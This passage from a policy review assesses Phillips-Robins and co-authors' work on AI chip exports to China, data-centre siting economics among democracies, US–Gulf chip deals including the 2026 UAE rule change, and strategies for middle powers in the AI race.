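Many former officials thought any such sale was a mistake. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the *New York Times* that the United States was "literally handing away our advantage". Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at the National Security Council, warned that the exports could decide the AI race, because China already had strong engineers and plenty of electricity.

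The Institute for Progress supported this position on economic grounds, arguing that China cannot make enough chips to meet its own demand, so American chips would add to its supply instead of replacing Huawei's. If factories were short of capacity, each Hopper made for China could also mean fewer Blackwells for the United States and its allies. CNAS doubted that exporters could honestly certify that their sales would not cause such a reduction, given that TSMC's chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. It also thought the screening conditions were nearly unenforceable because they relied on Chinese companies to report their customers even when the Communist Party did not want them to.

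Others questioned what the United States would gain. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) pointed out that buyers of American chips can run any model on them. Of 103 Chinese AI models from the previous year, developers had trained 100 on American hardware. The article recommended renting out chips in US data centres, where providers can check who uses them and cut off access.

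Phillips-Robins shared most of these premises, but he disagreed about how much harm limited sales would do and thought Washington could still restrict them. The critics have the stronger argument about whether to sell at all, since he offered little reason to expect a benefit. His approach is more useful to an official who has argued against sales and been overruled.

### Those who think chip controls fail or hurt American firms

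The administration and Nvidia raised the opposite objection. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had equated winning the AI race with market share. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

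There is good evidence that controls cost American companies money. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) cited Federal Reserve research finding that chip controls had cut the market value of US companies by more than $150 billion. They argued that companies facing a smaller market invest less in research, and that these companies' lobbying makes policy swing between strict and lax. They proposed combining stricter controls with tax credits for the companies affected. This also challenges Phillips-Robins and Tan's proposal, because companies can't be very certain of next year's sales when officials keep recalculating the ratio.

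Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) made a more basic objection, that compute no longer determines progress as it once did. Smugglers get around the controls, and developers such as DeepSeek have built competitive models with fewer resources by improving their methods. Bloomfield and Gordon noted that recent Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones. A 10-to-1 lead in compute has therefore not produced a comparable lead in models.

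That weakens any claim that a particular ratio guarantees a particular advantage, but compute still matters. Better methods also help developers who have more chips, and Phillips-Robins noted that Chinese developers consistently named the shortage of chips as their main constraint. Chinese companies also use rented and smuggled American chips, so a ratio of domestic stocks understates the compute they have.

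### How many chips reached China

For months, sales fell short of even the trickle that Phillips-Robins had predicted. *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had received any. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but amounted to "very few" chips, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

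Deliveries picked up in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cited the *Financial Times*. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A year earlier, a chip sold as part of a server in China had cost roughly $35,000 to $40,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 70,000 chips.

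Phillips-Robins was right about the quantity. Known sales were well below the couple of hundred thousand chips he thought the United States could accept, let alone the millions he feared. The main obstacle, however, was Beijing rather than Washington. US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, or as many as a million for ten companies. Beijing required separate approval for every purchase and wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

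By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Phillips-Robins had expected some resistance from Beijing, but he had put more weight on American officials releasing chips slowly in exchange for concessions. It is hard to trade chips for concessions when Beijing is blocking the chips itself. If Beijing let the stockpile in, China would receive about three times the number he considered tolerable.

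Counting only H200 sales also leaves out much of the compute that Chinese companies are trying to buy. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. By Phillips-Robins's own reasoning, enough weaker chips could matter more than a small number of H200s.

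## What did he propose for AI data centres in allied countries, the Gulf and middle powers?

The American lead in compute depends both on how many chips China can get and on how quickly the United States and its partners build data centres. Phillips-Robins wanted democracies to build faster and warned Washington against relying too heavily on the Gulf states. He argued this most fully in *The Compute Coalition* (2026), which he wrote with Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil, a visiting researcher at Carnegie who works on the economics of AI.

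### What decides where companies build

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy compared ten countries and concluded that a company choosing a site should care most about how soon it can switch on its chips. A data centre earns nothing until it has power, and a grid connection can take years. Many developers install gas turbines on site while they wait. This can save a year or more, but the electricity usually costs more, the turbines pollute, and one of the largest manufacturers has sold out through 2028. Wages and land prices matter less, because chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

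Their financial model estimates the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre. It adds up twelve years of revenue, subtracts equipment, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, and adds a final value of eight times average annual operating earnings. They assumed that an hour on an Nvidia GB200 chip would sell for $10 at first, that the chips would be busy 70 percent of the time, and that the owner would replace them every four years. They discounted future cash flows at about 6 percent a year after inflation. For each country they averaged two cases, one in which the company uses on-site gas power until the grid connection arrives and one in which it waits for the grid.

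An American data centre of this kind is worth about $10 billion in the model. The table shows how much of that value various changes would remove:

| Change | Loss (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Doubled electricity price | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | 172 |
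| Hot climate instead of one like Finland's | 60 |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a data centre's first chips would be running 24 months after approval in the United States and 42 months after approval in Germany. The extra 18 months would cost $877 million, or almost 9 percent of the project's value. To offset the delay alone, Germany would have to offer about 2.6 times what American states typically give in tax incentives. The calculation applies American costs to the German project, so it leaves out German taxes, electricity prices and building costs.

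The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranked first of the ten countries, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States in second place, and Germany ranked last. Speed can't fully explain the UAE's lead, because the UAE was only two months faster and a 3.5 percent advantage is worth about $350 million, roughly the cost of a six-month delay.

### How much weight the model can bear

The cost of delay comes mostly from discounting. If a company receives $10 billion of value a year late, a 6 percent discount rate reduces it by about $566 million, close to the model's $543 million, so the result is plausible for any very profitable data centre. If profits fall, delay costs less, but electricity costs the same. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises the value by 8.5 percent. If the same relationship holds in reverse, an 11 percent fall in revenue would make a doubled electricity price more costly than a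 year's delay. A doubling is an extreme case, so the paper's practical advice still holds, but its order of priorities is less certain than it appears.

The country rankings are less reliable because the model assumes that data centres earn the same revenue everywhere. When the authors checked cloud prices for older Nvidia chips, they found that South Korean prices were 23 percent higher. If that difference lasted, it would raise the value of a South Korean data centre by almost 40 percent, far more than the country loses through its 40-month wait. They acknowledged that South Korea might be more competitive than their ranking suggested.

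Their timelines also involved a lot of judgement. In data from the research group Epoch AI, American projects took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because Epoch AI may track unusually fast projects. Their estimate for India's grid relied heavily on two projects by one company, and their Emirati estimate relied largely on a single unfinished campus. The timelines also leave out early land permitting and planning, so the model can't estimate how much time reforming that stage would save.

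### Why the location of compute matters

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argued that a government gains from having data centres on its soil even if a foreign company owns them. It can tax, inspect and regulate them, and its armed forces depend less on providers abroad who might cut them off in a crisis. They compared a large host to a member of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They thought even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a country influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

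They also thought the distribution of compute would affect the contest between democracies and authoritarian states. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14 percent, but China generated almost two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and could override local opposition to new projects. They feared that AI would help authoritarian rulers monitor dissent and depend less on workers who might demand political rights. They also expected such governments to hide failures, making serious accidents more likely, and argued that a clear democratic lead would reduce the pressure on everyone else to neglect safety.

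The case for hosting is strongest on tax revenue and military access. It is weaker on control over AI because, as the authors conceded, the host does not automatically control the AI models and still needs foreign chips and regular updates. The OPEC comparison is also flawed because data centres, unlike oil fields, can be built elsewhere, often for only a few percent more according to the model, so companies will avoid a country that seems likely to switch theirs off.

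### What they wanted democracies to do

The three doubted that the United States could build enough by itself. AI data centres may need more than 100 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2030, and local opposition to American projects was growing. Canada has hydroelectric power, Australia has sun, and northern Europe has wind and a cool climate. The authors therefore proposed a loose network of democracies, without a formal organisation. At home, they thought each government should:

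- charge developers fees as projects pass milestones, so that speculative requests drop out of the queue for grid connections;
- give faster reviews to projects that use clean energy, pay for grid upgrades or meet other public goals;
- reward data centres that can cut their demand at peak times;
- let new power plants connect before all the transmission upgrades are ready, as Texas does;
- support production of transformers, turbines and other scarce parts if a lack of investment is causing the shortage;
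- speed up permits for cleaner on-site power, such as solar panels with batteries, and consider financial support for it;
- avoid tariffs on AI servers, and train or admit more engineers.

The Texas method has the best evidence behind it. Projects in Texas connect to the grid in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States. Britain made a similar change in 2010 and cut the average wait by five years, but unlike Texas, it has to pay power plants to switch off when the grid is full, which costs at least £1 billion a year.

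Phillips-Robins and colleagues opposed electricity subsidies and long tax breaks for data centres, because a project that can get power should make money without them. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save an eligible data centre more than $500 million, about what a company gains by opening a year earlier, but at public expense. They also wanted developers to invest in the places where they build, since local opposition can delay a project for years.

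Their international proposals included faster screening of investments from allied countries, common rules on transparency and safety testing, joint safety research, and shared investment in critical minerals. A tax agreement could stop governments from undercutting one another. They also suggested giving coalition members preferential access to chips. This would bring back something like the diffusion rule's tiers, though perhaps on terms Washington had negotiated with its allies.

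They said they wanted to change where companies build, not to speed up the whole industry. That is hard to reconcile with a list of measures that mostly make building faster, unless something else, such as the supply of chips, limits how much companies can build in total.

### The Gulf deals

The Biden administration had already tried to bring the UAE closer in 2024 through a deal between Microsoft and G42, the Emirati state-backed AI company. The US government was not a formal party, but senior officials publicly supported the deal, and the negotiators focused on security commitments and progress that Washington could verify. According to *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, the deal inspired the diffusion rule. Phillips-Robins was working for Raimondo at the time, but public sources don't show whether he was involved.

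The deals Trump announced in May 2025 were much larger. The UAE could reportedly buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. G42 and its American partners would build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, would start with 18,000 chips.

In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. They thought that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on course to build data centres as large as the leading American ones. They counted each of Nvidia's newest chips as about 2.5 H100s, so if G42 received 100,000 of them a year, it would have 500,000 H100-equivalents after two years, not counting the chips that American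 companies installed nearby.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also wanted strict conditions on companies receiving large numbers of chips. These companies would have to cut their financial ties to China, remove Chinese technology, meet American cybersecurity standards, report where the chips were, and ask permission before passing them on. Chinese customers would not be allowed to use the chips remotely for military work or to train advanced models. But they did not favour a complete ban on Chinese users, because they saw some benefit in keeping Chinese companies dependent on foreign cloud services. Washington could enforce the terms because AI chips last only three to five years, and it could refuse replacements to a buyer that broke the terms.

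In return, the two wanted Gulf governments to limit their investment in Chinese AI and chipmaking. They gave less weight to promises to invest in the United States, which often included projects already under way. When the *New York Times* reported that American negotiators seemed ready to offer the UAE chips without major concessions, Phillips-Robins called it "the world's weakest negotiation", according to Alaska Native News' *'Incredible Corruption'*.

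His Just Security author page also lists *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, which discusses questions the announcements had left open, including who would control chips that American companies rented from G42 and what penalties Washington could impose if the UAE broke the terms. The article warns that building in the Gulf could ease the pressure to fix permitting and power shortages in the United States, and raises the possibility that officials who disliked the deals would hold up the licences.

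The Commerce Department was slow to approve exports, and did not authorise the first 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain until November 2025. Those were enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, well within the range that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had called manageable.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department largely gave up this control when BIS moved the UAE into Group A:5, alongside traditional allies in Europe and Asia. BIS's lettered country groups help determine which exports need a licence. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors criticised the change that month in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

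Their legal argument was that Washington had imposed its security conditions through export licences, so officials could not impose them on sales that no longer needed a licence. G42 could now buy millions of chips, and the limits on remote use by Chinese companies no longer applied. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since dealt with part of this problem.

The authors also thought the United States had received very little. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company, but the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. They thought Israel and Saudi Arabia would probably ask for the same treatment.

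The article also drew attention to financial ties between Trump's family and G42's royal owner. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee wrote in *American National Security for Sale* that investors linked to the UAE had put half a billion dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the inauguration. They also counted at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. The report is partisan, and the timing does not prove that the investment bought any decision, but it is a good reason for Congress to investigate.

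Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* is more favourable to the deals, which it says could tie Gulf states to American technology and direct their money towards American AI. That is plausible, but it works best if Washington keeps some power to withhold chips, and the July rule gave up much of that power.

The war with Iran may limit what the UAE can do with its new access. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. *The Compute Coalition* estimates that if a shorter war delayed projects by six months and moderately raised insurance and construction costs, a data centre in the UAE would be worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. If a longer war caused a year's delay and higher costs, it would be worth 7.8 percent less, and the UAE would fall from first place to sixth.

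### Advice for middle powers

In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos access to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order, but Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy saw it as a warning to middle powers, meaning countries with some economic weight but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. They advised these countries in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026).

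They argued that the right strategy depends on how fast the best AI systems improve and how far they stay ahead of open or cheap alternatives. They called this gap the "frontier premium". Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap produces four scenarios. The most dangerous for middle powers is "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the gap is large. In this scenario, a few companies keep their methods secret, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and security agencies restrict who may use the best models.

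In that world, a country needs something that would make Washington reluctant to cut it off, such as an essential position in the AI supply chain. The three thought such leverage would be useful in almost every scenario, so governments should look for it before they know which one will occur. Where the best choice is unclear, they advised governments to keep their options open and hedge against the worst outcomes, but not to wait for certainty. Taiwan, for example, invested in semiconductors long before anyone could be sure they would matter so much.

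The advice is sound for countries that already have something scarce, like the Netherlands with its lithography machines, but less useful for countries with no such industry. *The Compute Coalition* suggests that such a country could become a data centre hub, but hubs are easier to replace than the only supplier of a machine. The two papers are also in tension, since Washington may hesitate to depend on allies that are looking for ways to put pressure on it.

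### Adopting AI or building it

Some analysts think middle powers should concentrate on using AI well. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argued that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting the best AI to their governments and economies. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes the practical argument that factories, hospitals and shipping companies can get most of the benefit from models that are merely close to the best.

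The adoption strategy works well if the most advanced models offer only a small advantage over the ones behind them. That seems to have been the case so far, since Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. The strategy becomes risky if the gap widens and Washington restricts access again. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy treated adoption as one strategy among several. Their caution seems justified, because a country that has reorganised its hospitals and ministries around foreign AI has more to lose if it is cut off.

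Others want middle powers to have more capacity of their own. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", the ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with national interests, which need not mean building everything at home. Chatham House recommends that countries choosing to specialise invest in one or two areas of strength and trade those skills for guaranteed access to advanced models. This is very close to the supply-chain strategy that Phillips-Robins and his co-authors preferred. For many other countries, Chatham House thinks deliberate alignment with the United States or China makes the most sense.

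Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is more ambitious about joint action, describing how Europe, Japan, South Korea and others could use binding agreements on public purchasing to create a market large enough for their own suppliers. Anton Leicht, co-author of *The Race Worth Winning*, went further in a podcast that Tom Reed wrote up, proposing that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years.

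Leicht's budget would be $125 billion a year. *The Compute Coalition* put the biggest American technology companies' spending on compute at about $670 billion in 2026, more than five times as much. A coalition on Leicht's budget would probably struggle to match the best American models, but it might build one good enough to keep essential services running if Washington cut off access.
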